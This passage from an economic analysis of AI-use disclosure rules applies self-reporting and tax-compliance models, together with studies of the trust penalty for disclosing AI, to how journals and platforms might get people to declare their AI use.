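This removes the most useful tool in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, the power to lower r. An enforcer with weak detection can still get polluters to confess by setting r below the expected penalty. If a marketplace catches 2 percent of concealed AI use and can impose a penalty of 400 euros, declaring is cheaper only for sellers who lose about 8 euros or less by it. If buyers mark AI pictures down by 100 euros, the marketplace cannot reduce that discount to 8. It can raise q or F, or keep declarations confidential, which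 would make declaring cheaper for sellers but leave buyers uninformed.

The audience's reaction also discourages AI use, whether or not anyone intended that. Suppose two writers would each lose 100 euros by declaring, and AI would save the first 50 euros' worth of work and the second 150. If concealment costs 20 euros on average, both use AI and hide it. If stricter enforcement raises that cost to 120 euros, the second writer uses AI and declares it, while the first goes back to writing unaided. The stricter rule ends two cases of concealment but adds only one declaration, so counting declarations would capture only half of its effect.

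### People who can lower their risk

So far q has been something the enforcer sets, but people who conceal AI use can lower it by stripping out metadata, running a text through a paraphrasing tool or deleting their chat history. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, studied offenders who spend money or effort on avoiding detection. He found two further advantages of self-reporting. People who report themselves don't waste resources on avoiding detection, and the government can sometimes deter offences with less enforcement because fewer people are trying to hide them.

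Evasion tools can change a writer's decision to declare. Suppose D is 100 euros, F is 1,100 euros and q is 0.1. Concealment costs 120 euros on average, so the writer declares. Then a paraphrasing tool that costs 10 euros comes out and halves the risk of being caught. Concealment now costs an average of 70 euros, 10 for the tool and 60 in expected losses, so the writer stays silent.

The enforcer could restore honesty by raising F to 1,700 euros. But a larger penalty also makes evasion more valuable. Halving the risk was worth 60 euros to the writer under the old penalty and is worth 90 under the new one, so writers would pay more for tools that do this. Raising q by a method that people can't easily evade, such as a record held by someone else, doesn't have this side effect.

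Some people are also less likely to be caught than others, even if they make no special effort to avoid it. A writer who pastes chatbot paragraphs into an article leaves more evidence than one who asks a chatbot for an outline and writes every sentence herself. Innes (2000) argues in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* that the best enforcement scheme gets only some violators to report. Often these are the people most likely to be caught, whom the ordinary penalty would otherwise punish too heavily, while the rest stay silent and risk being caught.

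Averages are misleading when people differ like this. Suppose D is 100 euros and F is 900, so that declaring is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is at least 10 percent. Half of a journal's 200 AI-using authors have a 30 percent risk, and the other half have a 2 percent risk. The average is 16 percent, which is above the threshold, but only the first half declare. To persuade the second half, the journal would need a penalty of 4,900 euros, about 21 times what the first half require.

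The journal could easily miss the problem, because the authors it was likely to catch have declared, and it will catch only about two of the 100 who haven't. It might take those two cases as evidence that almost everyone is honest.

In some models of law enforcement, offenders learn their own chance of being caught after the offence and then decide whether to come forward. An author can likewise gauge the risk by running a finished paper through a public AI detector. Suppose the author initially puts the risk at 12 percent, which is enough to make declaring worthwhile in the last example. The detector's score then moves that estimate to either 22 percent or 2 percent. At 2 percent, the author stays silent. Authors can therefore find out when concealment is safe by using the same tool that editors use to catch it.

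The condition depends on what people believe q to be. Kaplow and Shavell list underestimated risk as one reason offenders stay silent even when confessing would be cheaper, alongside discounts that are too small and a well-founded expectation of escape. Overestimated risk, however, can help the enforcer. If a journal catches 2 percent of concealment but its authors believe it catches 15 percent, a penalty of 900 euros satisfies the condition when D is 100, at least until somebody publishes the real figure.

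### The personal cost of lying

There is good evidence that people mind lying, which the calculation has so far left out. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, a participant rolls a die, reports the number and receives more money for a higher report. Nobody else sees the roll, so q is zero. The researchers can't identify individual liars, but they can compare the reports with how often each number should come up.

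Participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If a die roll paid one euro per point, honest reports would earn 3.50 euros on average, while someone who cared only about money would always report a six and earn 6 euros. The average result corresponds to about 4.10 euros. Larger rewards made almost no difference across a range from a few cents to 50 dollars, and people who had to report repeatedly did not drift towards the most profitable lie.

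Call this personal cost L, the amount a person would pay to avoid telling the lie. It differs from F because a liar bears it even if nobody finds out. Concealment now costs q(D + F) + L, so a person declares if

D ≤ q(D + F) + L,

and the penalty has to satisfy F ≥ (D(1 − q) − L)/q. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty, in euros, when D is 100.

| Detection probability | L = 0 | L = 20 | L = 50 |
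|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.6 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| q = 0.1 | 900 | 700 | 400 |
| q = 0.02 | 4,900 | 3,900 | 2,400 |

A reluctance to lie matters most where detection is weakest. Each euro of L replaces 1/q euros of penalty, which is 50 euros when q is 0.02. Someone whose L is at least D will declare even without enforcement.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why participants held back from lying. Of the explanations they tested, only those that combined a desire to be honest with a desire to be seen as honest fitted all the results.

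One experiment varied how common the well-paid outcome was. When its true share rose from 10 to 60 percent, the proportion of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points, presumably because the claim looked less suspicious. If the same is true of AI disclosure, AI use was easiest to hide when it was rare and "no AI" was a believable answer. As AI use spreads, people should feel more uncomfortable giving that answer falsely.

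In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could later see which reports were false, though they could not link them to names. Lying carried no penalty, yet people exaggerated less. This suggests that a log of AI use could make declarations more honest even if nobody is ever fined because of it. By contrast, changing people's beliefs about how often others reported the well-paid outcome had no significant effect. Hearing that everyone else lies may therefore not make an author much more willing to lie, although reporting a die roll in a laboratory is very different from working in a competitive profession.

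A published paper or a steady client can be worth far more than 50 dollars, and the experiments can't show whether L holds up at those stakes. They also left out audits by design, so they don't show whether people are as reluctant to lie when an enforcer threatens them with a fine.

The low declaration rates in journals are still compatible with a strong dislike of lying. A participant who rolls a two knows it is a two and has to enter a number, whereas an author can often leave a box blank. Leaving it blank probably feels less like lying than writing down a falsehood, so L is likely to be smaller for a blank box than for a signed "no".

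Many participants who lied did not tell the most profitable lie. In almost all the experiments with six outcomes, people reported the second-best one more often than it would occur by chance. An author who had a chatbot draft half the discussion section and declares "language editing" is doing something similar. Readers will hold little against the author for that statement, and it is close enough to the truth to be easier to write than "no AI".

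## What it costs to admit AI use

The penalty needed to make honesty worthwhile rises with D, the loss from being known to have used AI. Researchers have measured D by asking people how far they trust someone who admits using AI, by changing the label on a text, and by tracking real financial outcomes. Their estimates range from zero to about 40 percent.

### Lost trust

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people trust someone less after that person admits using AI. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to their article *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility* (2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 percent when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Investors trusted a firm 18 percent less when its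 ads disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 percent less when the designers disclosed it.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and that none of the wordings they tested prevented it. Requiring everyone to disclose therefore doesn't remove this loss of trust, at least while people still see AI use as unusual. Trust fell less among evaluators who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell.

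Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. For a person who conceals AI use, this extra loss is part of F, and the audience imposes it without an enforcer. But it affects only those who are found out. Suppose a designer would lose 20 percent of a client's trust by disclosing AI use and 30 percent by being exposed. If the chance of exposure is one in two, a designer who hides the AI use loses 15 percent on average, which is still less than the loss from disclosure. Disclosure would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were above two in three.

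Schilke and Reimann (2026) looked for the reasons in a later study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, by analysing written interviews and then running an experiment with invented scenarios. People who learned that someone had used AI saw that person's way of working as less typical, then saw the person as less committed to the job and less authentic, and trusted them less. Two of these judgments concern the person's effort and sincerity, so a client may think less of a designer even when the design is good.

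### Lower ratings, and sometimes less money

The drop is smaller when people rate a piece of writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) report 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing after being told who had supposedly written it. Ratings fell when participants believed an AI model had written the text or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2 percent, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

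A smaller experiment, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), found no reliable drop in ratings. Each of 254 people read one of two 200-word stories, both written by the AI model Claude. The story was credited to a named human author, credited to the AI, or shown with no author line. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human name and 4.52 with the AI's, a gap of about 4 percent that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to reliably detect a drop of 6 percent, so it doesn't contradict the larger one.

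The label did change how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed that it took 148 minutes when it was labeled as human-written and six minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more. Participants who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story with the AI label, while those who liked AI showed little or no such reluctance.

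Low ratings don't always lead to lost money. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half of their 654 participants believed Brown had written it, and the other half knew ChatGPT had. The story stopped halfway through, and to read the end, participants could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or spend up to six minutes copying out text.

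The group that knew about the AI rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, a modest but clear difference, but on average offered only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes less. More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even they offered about as much for the AI story. The sums were tiny, though, and everyone had already read half the story. An author could still lose sales if some readers would never open a book with an AI label.

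On 29 August 2023, the crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring creators to state whether and how they had used AI, and it shows the answer on the project's page. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) examined 35,832 projects that closed in the year before or after the change. They counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". After the rule took effect, the money raised by AI-related projects fell 39.8 percent relative to all other projects, and their number of backers fell 23.9 percent.

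The two groups had followed similar trends before August 2023, which makes the rule a plausible cause. But only 1,220 projects declared AI use. If AI-related projects were spread evenly over the two years, about 3,060 closed under the rule, and only about 39 percent of those declared. The 39.8 percent loss is therefore an average over AI-related projects that declared and those that didn't. The loss could be larger among those that declared, or backers could have turned against AI projects for other reasons around the same time.

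Wang and Liang also found that projects declaring heavy reliance on AI raised about 55 percent less than those declaring a supporting role for it, after adjusting for other features of the project and the declaration. Projects with detailed declarations raised about twice as much as those with vague ones, and projects with very upbeat declarations raised about 40 percent less. In a follow-up experiment, participants judged creators who used AI heavily to be less competent than those who used it lightly.

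A creator who has used AI heavily therefore has reason to declare light use. A more detailed disclosure may reduce the loss, but not everywhere. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews an experiment in which detailed disclosures on news articles lowered readers' trust and subscriptions, although the readers said they preferred detail.

The evidence from Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, is weaker. Steam has required developers to disclose their use of generative AI since January 2024. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) reports that about a fifth of the games released in 2025 carried a disclosure. In one comparison, the share of positive reviews was 11.9 percentage points lower for games with a disclosure than for games without one. The paper cautions against attributing this gap to the label, because every game in the comparison group had at least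 80 percent positive reviews, so the group was unusually well liked to begin with.

*Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam* (2026) compared similar games with and without an AI disclosure and found more complaints about AI in the negative reviews of those with one. The label could be provoking complaints, or players could dislike what AI did to the game. Some players also check the developer's statement against what they see. According to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026), developers who disclose AI audio but not the AI images that players can spot get no credit for the partial disclosure.

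### Where the loss is small

The loss seems to be larger when the audience has to rely more on the person behind the work. Kickstarter backers pay for something that doesn't exist yet, so they have to guess whether the creator can deliver it. Abel and Johnson's participants could judge the writing for themselves from half the story. This is an interpretation, because no experiment has varied reliance on the creator alone.

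Other findings are consistent with this. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which people who learned that AI was used trusted the quality of the text just as much but thought its creator was less qualified. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects otherwise. People scrolling through short videos have little reason to care how hard the maker worked, and according to research that Wang and Liang cite, disclosure can even make them more willing to engage if they think the AI is capable.

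People decide whether to declare AI use based on how much they expect it to hurt them, which may differ from the harm measured in an experiment. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents worried that a simple label would make others think they had done no work. One said they would "probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Shame hurts even if no reader thinks less of the work, and it may help explain why so few authors declare AI use in journals. Several respondents were more willing to describe what they had used AI for than to accept a simple label.

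### A model with three choices

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models creators on a platform such as YouTube, where audiences differ in how much they dislike AI. Each creator makes one work. A human-made work is worth 1 to viewers and costs c to make. An AI-made work is worth v and costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. The platform keeps a share r of the revenue.

When viewers know that AI made a work, they value it at only fv, where f, also between 0 and 1, is the share of the value that remains after the work is labeled. D is therefore (1 − f)v. Creators with more tolerant audiences have a higher f. If a creator hides the AI use and the platform finds out, viewers value the work at fkv, where k is below 1 because exposure further reduces their trust. The platform also imposes a penalty F, which in this model excludes the lost trust because k already accounts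 for it.

The creator has three choices:

| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Use no AI | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and declare it | (1 − r)fv − δc |
| Use AI and conceal it | (1 − r)[(1 − q)v + q(fkv − F)] − δc |

The production cost and the platform's share are the same whether or not an AI user declares, so they drop out of that comparison. Declaring is at least as good as concealing if

fv ≥ (1 − q)v + q(fkv − F).

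Moving the terms with f to the left gives fv(1 − qk) ≥ (1 − q)v − qF. The cutoff is therefore

f* = ((1 − q)v − qF) / (v(1 − qk)).

AI users declare their use when their f is above f* and conceal it when their f is below. This is the general condition for declaring, with D and the loss of trust expressed in terms of the audience.

Suppose AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), the platform catches 60 percent of concealed AI use (q = 0.6), and exposure removes a further fifth of the value (k = 0.8). With no penalty, creators declare AI use only if their work would keep at least 77 percent of its value under an AI label (f* = 0.4/0.52 ≈ 0.77). A penalty of 30 percent of the work's value lowers this cutoff to 42 percent. A penalty of two thirds lowers it to zero, so no AI user gains by concealing.

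The creators whose audiences most dislike AI have the most reason to hide it, so AI labels will be scarcest where viewers would most want them. With no penalty, an AI user with an f of 0.2 can expect revenue of 0.50 by concealing AI use and 0.20 by declaring it. At an f of 0.7, the figures are 0.74 and 0.70. The gap narrows as f rises because more tolerant viewers reduce an honest creator's revenue less.

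But a creator with a hostile audience may avoid AI altogether. Suppose a human-made work costs 0.5 to make, an AI-made one costs 0.2, and the platform keeps 30 percent. With no penalty, three creators would have these payoffs:

| Audience | No AI | AI declared | AI concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile (f = 0.2) | **0.20** | −0.06 | 0.15 |
| Lukewarm (f = 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.25** |
| Tolerant (f = 0.9) | 0.20 | **0.43** | 0.38 |

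The creator with the hostile audience works by hand, because being caught using AI would destroy most of the work's value. If f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 36 percent of creators work by hand, 41 percent conceal their AI use and 23 percent declare it.

Better AI changes the first creator's decision. If AI work is worth 1.5, concealing it yields 0.32 even when f is 0.2, and nobody works by hand any more. The creators who used to do so now conceal, which brings the share of concealers to 77 percent. The other 23 percent declare, the same share as before, because without a penalty v cancels out of the formula for f*.

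### When a platform gains from a mandate

Wu and colleagues compare the mandate with a rule under which nobody has to declare AI use and the platform labels any AI work it detects. Under that rule, the audience values detected work less, as it usually does with AI work, but the creator faces no penalty and no extra loss of trust.

The platform's interests differ from the creators' because it takes a share of the revenue but pays none of the production costs. In the example with v = 1, a creator with an f of 0.4 uses AI if nobody has to declare it, because it saves 0.3 in costs. Viewers discount the work whenever the platform labels it, so it is worth 0.64 on average, compared with 1 for human work. The creator is still better off, but the platform loses revenue. A mandate with a large enough penalty makes the creator return to working by hand.

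At v = 1, a penalty of about 0.17 is enough to end concealment. The share of creators working by hand then rises from 29 percent without the mandate to 57 percent with it, and the other 43 percent use AI and declare it. The platform's revenue rises by about 7 percent, but creators' total earnings after costs fall by about 14 percent, and they lose more than the platform gains. In the model, creators as a group always lose from a mandate, even when the platform profits.

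The mandate raises the platform's revenue only when v is between about 0.57 and 1.44, given the costs in this example. If v is lower, nobody uses AI, so the mandate has no effect. If v is higher, AI work is so good that the platform would rather have more of it, with fewer labels. The range also depends on how much AI saves, because when AI is cheaper, more creators use it for work that their viewers will discount.

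The best penalty changes in a similar way. If the platform has to keep the mandate, its best penalty in the example is 0.17 at v = 1, 0.37 from about 1.3 to 1.76, and zero above 1.76. A penalty makes some creators declare their AI use, so viewers always discount their work, not only when the platform detects the AI. It makes others work by hand, which produces work worth much less than what AI could make when AI is this good. Both reactions reduce the platform's revenue, and once AI is good enough, no positive penalty is worth imposing.

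A platform at this point would do better to drop the mandate too. With q = 0.6 and k = 0.8, it earns about 7 percent less with a mandate and no penalty than with no mandate, because creators who are caught still lose their viewers' trust and some others declare work that might have escaped detection.

The mandate does reduce the amount of unlabeled AI work that viewers see. In the example with v = 1, such work falls from 29 percent of everything on the platform to zero. Wu and colleagues also find that the mandate raises average quality if AI is worse than people and can lower it if AI is better. Their measure of quality ignores the audience's discount, so it leaves out the value that viewers place on knowing whether AI made the work.

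### Testing the assumptions

In the model, f is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This assumption affects how many creators conceal but not the cutoff, so a platform that knew its creators' real values of f could still use the formula. The experiments give a rough idea of what those values might be. The table uses three of their results to calculate the smallest penalty that makes declaring worthwhile, with v = 1 and k = 0.8. The calculation treats lower ratings and lost trust as lost revenue, which probably overstates D.

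| Result | f | F needed if q = 0.6 | F needed if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing rated 6% lower | 0.94 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Graphic designers trusted 20% less | 0.80 | 0 | 1.64 |
| Kickstarter projects raised 40% less | 0.60 | 0.15 | 3.48 |

If the platform catches 60 percent of concealment, most creators need little or no penalty to make them honest. If it catches 10 percent, a creator who would lose 40 percent of a work's 1,000-euro value by declaring needs a penalty of about 3,480 euros. Wu and colleagues assume that q is always above one half because they equate it with the accuracy of the platform's detector. A platform that scans only some uploads, or ignores some of what it finds, will have a lower q. The k of 0.8 is also an assumption. Schilke and Reimann's results support a value below 1 but don't establish that it is 0.8.

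The model also assumes that the detector makes mistakes equally often in both directions, so at 60 percent accuracy it would wrongly flag 40 percent of human-made work. This is harmless in the model because creators can appeal without losing anything and always win. If each appeal instead reduced the creator's payoff by 0.1 through lost time and views, creators who work by hand would lose 0.04 on average. In the example without a penalty, the share of creators who work by hand would fall from 36 to 24 percent, and those who stopped would switch to concealed AI. The cutoff f* would stay the same because it depends only on the payoffs from the two ways of using AI. A platform could therefore see no change in its declarations even as false flags drove honest creators away from human work.

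The model also gives undetected AI work its full value, but real audiences often suspect AI use even when nobody has declared it. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, readers suspected AI in books that carried no AI label. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) found that employers on a hiring platform gave less weight to tailored cover letters after an AI writing tool became available there, although nobody had declared using it. Employers who had hired on the platform before the tool came out reacted more strongly.

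When viewers are suspicious of unlabeled work, AI users gain less by hiding their AI use. If viewers value everything without an AI label at 80 percent of its quality, the cutoff in the example without a penalty falls from 0.77 to 0.62, so more AI users declare. But people who work by hand lose the same 20 percent, and honestly declaring that they didn't use AI prevents this loss only if viewers believe them.

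Finally, the platform in the model maximizes only revenue. A scientific journal or a university also wants to know who did the work, and may keep a penalty long after a video platform would have dropped it. Governments can also keep the duty to disclose in place, but they often depend on platforms to do the checking. A platform that earns more from unlabelled AI work has little reason to look hard for it unless it faces consequences for poor checking. India's rules are meant to create those consequences by putting the platform's protection from liability at risk.

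## What tax audits show about honest reporting

Tax provides better evidence about honest reporting than any other kind of compulsory self-reporting. A platform can't measure how many of its creators lie about AI without finding out how they made their work, which it usually can't do. Tax authorities have the same difficulty with income, but they are much better equipped to check. Every year they collect millions of declarations from people who would save money by falsifying them. Some authorities pick returns at random and have trained auditors examine the bank statements, invoices and receipts behind them. Because the selection is random, the results describe taxpayers in general, not only those who looked suspicious. Researchers have also persuaded several authorities to vary audits and warnings experimentally.

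### A gamble that most people decline

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard model of tax evasion in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). A taxpayer knows their own income, but the authority doesn't, and the taxpayer chooses how much to declare. They keep the tax on any undeclared income if they aren't audited, but pay more than the ordinary tax rate on it if they are. The model assumes that taxpayers dislike risk and weigh the two outcomes accordingly.

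The condition for honesty is the same as for AI use, D ≤ q(D + F), except that D is now the tax due instead of the cost of declaring. In the United States, the civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax, so evasion pays on average unless the chance of detection, q, is at least 57 percent. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits fewer than one in a hundred individual returns. Someone who hides $1,000 of tax at a 1 percent risk of detection saves $1,000 and loses an average of $17.50 in back tax and penalties.

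The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) estimates that Americans nevertheless pay 85 percent of their tax voluntarily and on time.

Risk aversion can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. Economists measure it with a coefficient that is 0 for someone who cares only about the average outcome, and they usually estimate it to be in the low single digits. But the model predicts that a person who earns $50,000, owes a flat 20 percent tax and faces a 1 percent risk of being caught will declare half of their income only if their coefficient is about 23.

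The model also predicts that everyone will cheat at least a little whenever the odds favour it, but many people don't cheat at all. *An Evasive Topic*, a review of the theory, discusses other assumptions about taxpayers' preferences that might explain this. One candidate is a personal cost of lying, the L of the earlier calculation. But an experiment in Denmark suggests a simpler explanation for much of the puzzle, that the audit rate is a poor measure of q.

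### The Danish experiment

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. Auditors thoroughly examined a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen employees and people on benefits from both halves, but not to the self-employed. Some letters said that an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would be audited.

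The researchers separated income by whether someone other than the taxpayer reports it to the tax authority. Danish employers, banks and pension funds send the authority a record of what they pay each person. Such a record is a *third-party report*, meaning information about the reporter's conduct that someone else gives to the enforcer. For other income, such as a small business's takings, the authority has little beyond the taxpayer's own figure.

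Auditors in Denmark found almost no tax evasion on income that third parties had reported, but a great deal on self-reported income. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income there.

The randomised part of the experiment confirms the pattern. If people had been hiding third-party-reported income, the threat of an audit should have made some of them declare more of it, but neither the letters nor the earlier audits had any effect. Both raised self-reported income, so the threats were credible enough to make people declare income they had been hiding.

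This largely solves the puzzle. When an employer has already reported a salary, the tax authority can check the employee's return against it by computer, without an audit. An employee who leaves the salary out will almost certainly be caught. If the chance of detection, q, is 0.95, a penalty of about 5 percent of the tax is enough to make evasion unprofitable. The low audit rate matters only for income that nobody else has reported.

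Kleven and colleagues also tested whether people cheat more when honesty costs more, by comparing Danish taxpayers just above and just below incomes where the tax rate jumps. Higher rates increased evasion of self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal responses such as rearranging one's affairs to owe less. Taxpayers' honesty depended much more on whether somebody else had reported the income than on the tax rate. The same may not hold for AI use, because D can be zero for one creator and 40 percent of revenue for another, a much larger difference than the jumps in a tax schedule.

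The experiment randomised audits and letters but not types of income. People who want to cheat can choose work that pays in cash, so the difference in evasion between the two types of income partly reflects who earns them. Auditors can also check income more easily when it has left a record. A builder's cash wages appear in no employer's report and may escape the auditor too. "Almost no evasion" therefore applies only to wages that an employer has reported.

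### Misreporting by visibility in the United States

The IRS groups income by *visibility*, which is how much information it receives about that income from third parties. For each group, it estimates the share of income that goes unreported, after subtracting overstatements, and the tax lost as a result.

| What the IRS receives from others | Examples | Share misreported | Tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
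| A full report, and tax withheld in advance | Wages | 1% | $9 billion |
| A full report | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22 billion |
| Little or nothing | Sole traders' profits, farm income, rent | 55% | $179 billion |

The IRS gets partial information about partnership income and capital gains, which account for another $71 billion. Almost half of the tax lost to individuals' underreporting comes from the income least visible to the IRS, although wages make up far more of what Americans earn.

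These percentages come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumed that behaviour had not changed when it projected the losses for 2022. The estimates also include a statistical correction for income that auditors missed, so the 55 percent is partly a model's output. Barry Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it made the projections, has criticised it for postponing an update due in autumn 2025. He points out in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the delay makes it harder to judge how recent changes in tax law and staffing affect compliance.

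The figures include honest mistakes as well as lies, and missing AI declarations are ambiguous in the same way. *Tax Fraud* (2026), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tries to isolate the lies and estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year. The upper figure is more than twice the lower one, even though GAO had decades of random audits to draw on. Journals have nothing comparable, so they are unlikely to learn soon what share of the authors who declare nothing are concealing AI use.

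### Paper trails in Chile

A third party's records can deter tax evasion even if the third party doesn't send them to the tax authority. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) showed this with two experiments on value added tax (VAT) in Chile.

Chilean firms pay 19 percent VAT on the difference between their sales and what they spend on supplies. Suppose a mill sells flour to a bakery for 100,000 pesos. The mill would owe 19,000 pesos less if it left the sale off its books. But the bakery can subtract the same 19,000 pesos from its own bill if it has a receipt, so it asks for one. Because the two firms have opposite interests, their dealings leave a paper trail. The trail ends with the shopper who buys the bread, who has no tax to deduct and so no reason to want a receipt.

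In the first experiment, the tax authority wrote to more than 100,000 randomly chosen firms to warn them of a higher chance of an audit. VAT payments rose quickly, but much less on sales to other firms than on sales to consumers, even within firms that made both. Pomeranz concludes that firms had already been hiding less of their trade with other firms. Otherwise, we might expect a larger rise on those sales, since auditors can uncover a hidden sale more easily when the buyer holds a receipt.

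Most of these records were in handwritten books that the authority would see only during an audit. The chance that an auditor would compare two sets of books was enough to keep many firms honest.

Records were much less effective without audits. In the second experiment, the tax authority took firms it already suspected of evasion and told a random half of them that they would be audited. Their suppliers then began paying more VAT, but their customers did not. This fits the incentives, because a firm expecting an audit needs its suppliers' receipts to justify its deductions. The paper trail had therefore not kept these firms and their suppliers fully honest before the announcement.

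Taxpayers can also respond to checks on one item by misreporting another. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal studied firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had told were declaring less revenue than other people's records implied. The firms corrected their revenue, but for every extra dollar they declared, they also declared 96 cents more in costs. Costs were harder to check, so the government collected very little extra tax.

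### What people do after an audit

In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (2023), Arun Advani, William Elming and Jonathan Shaw followed more than 53,000 British tax returns from a random audit programme. Audited taxpayers reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. This additional tax made up 60 to 65 percent of the total revenue from an audit, more than the auditors recovered directly.

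Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their reporting after an audit, and the change lasted longer for stable sources of income. Advani and his co-authors think the audits worked because of the information they uncovered. Once the tax authority knows that someone lets out a flat, a later return that omits the rent looks odd. A general fear of auditors would not explain why the change lasted longer for stable income.

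An audit of an AI declaration would probably affect most people for less time, because finding a chatbot's paragraphs in one manuscript shows little about how the author wrote the next. A video channel that uses the same synthetic narrator every week is more like the flat, since a platform that has identified the voice once can expect it again.

Some taxpayers become less honest after an audit. Beer, Kasper and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Deter or Provoke Future Noncompliance?*, examined about 7,500 self-employed Americans. They estimated that taxpayers billed for more tax after an audit reported 64 percent more income the next year than they otherwise would have, while those the auditors cleared reported about 15 percent less. Because the IRS chose whom to audit, this evidence is weaker than evidence from random audits, but a laboratory experiment by Kasper and James Alm (2022) found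 something similar. Participants became more honest after audits that uncovered all their hidden income and less honest after audits that missed some of it.

One plausible reason is that a taxpayer who gets away with cheating learns how little auditors can detect. Suppose an author thinks a journal's checks are equally likely to catch 90 percent of concealed AI use or only 10 percent, so the author's estimate of q is 50 percent. If the author hides some AI use and the journal checks the paper and finds nothing, the author should now think weak checks are nine times as likely as strong ones, which lowers the estimate of q to 18 percent. A journal with a poor detector may therefore do better to check few papers and not disclose which ones it has cleared.

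### Warnings, appeals and oaths

Letters cost much less than audits, so tax authorities have tested them extensively. *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, a meta-analysis of these experiments by Armenak Antinyan and Zareh Asatryan, found that about a quarter of taxpayers typically complied without a letter. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral appeal, for example to fairness or to what taxes pay for, raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a warning about audits or penalties instead raised it by another 3.2 points. The gains seem to be short-lived.

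Many of these letters went to people who were late in filing or paying, which is different from lying on a form, so they are an imperfect guide to false declarations. A journal that adds "we check a sample of declarations" to its submission page might see honesty rise by a few percentage points, and by less if it only explains why transparency matters. The Danish letters suggest that the warning should also be specific, because people responded more strongly when told they would certainly be audited than when told they had a 50% chance of an audit.

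Honesty oaths work on a person's reluctance to lie. *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (Zickfeld et al., 2024) tested 21 oaths that researchers in the field had proposed and selected. In an online game, 21,506 people in Britain and the United States earned money and declared it for tax, some after taking one of the oaths and others without taking any. Ten oaths clearly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no reliable effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer.

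A publisher that writes its own pledge is therefore likely to pick an ineffective wording unless it tests several. Lying in the game also gained people only a few cents, so an oath that worked there may not work when an honest answer could lose an author a publication.

Signing a form at the top, before filling it in, does not appear to make people more honest than signing at the bottom. A well-known 2012 paper by Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that it did, but in 2020 the same researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the result. The journal retracted the original paper in 2021 because of evidence that somebody had fabricated data in one of its experiments.

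Where detection is weak, even a small gain from an oath can be worthwhile, because achieving the same gain without the oath would require a much larger penalty. But letters and oaths have effects of only a few percentage points, while misreporting in the United States falls from 55 percent to 6 percent or less when someone else reports the income in full. Some of that difference comes from who earns each type of income, but most of it is unlikely to.

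### Who could report AI use

A declaration of AI use is usually more like a sole trader's reported profit than a salary, because the person asking has no other record to check it against. Three kinds of organisation hold records that could be used for that check.

AI providers hold the most complete records of AI use. A chatbot company could in principle report each user's activity, as a Danish employer reports each worker's salary. But an employer reports to one authority, under one identification number, whereas a chatbot's output may end up with any of thousands of journals, schools and shops, and many users sign up with only an email address. The report would also reveal far more than a salary does, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and unpublished research.

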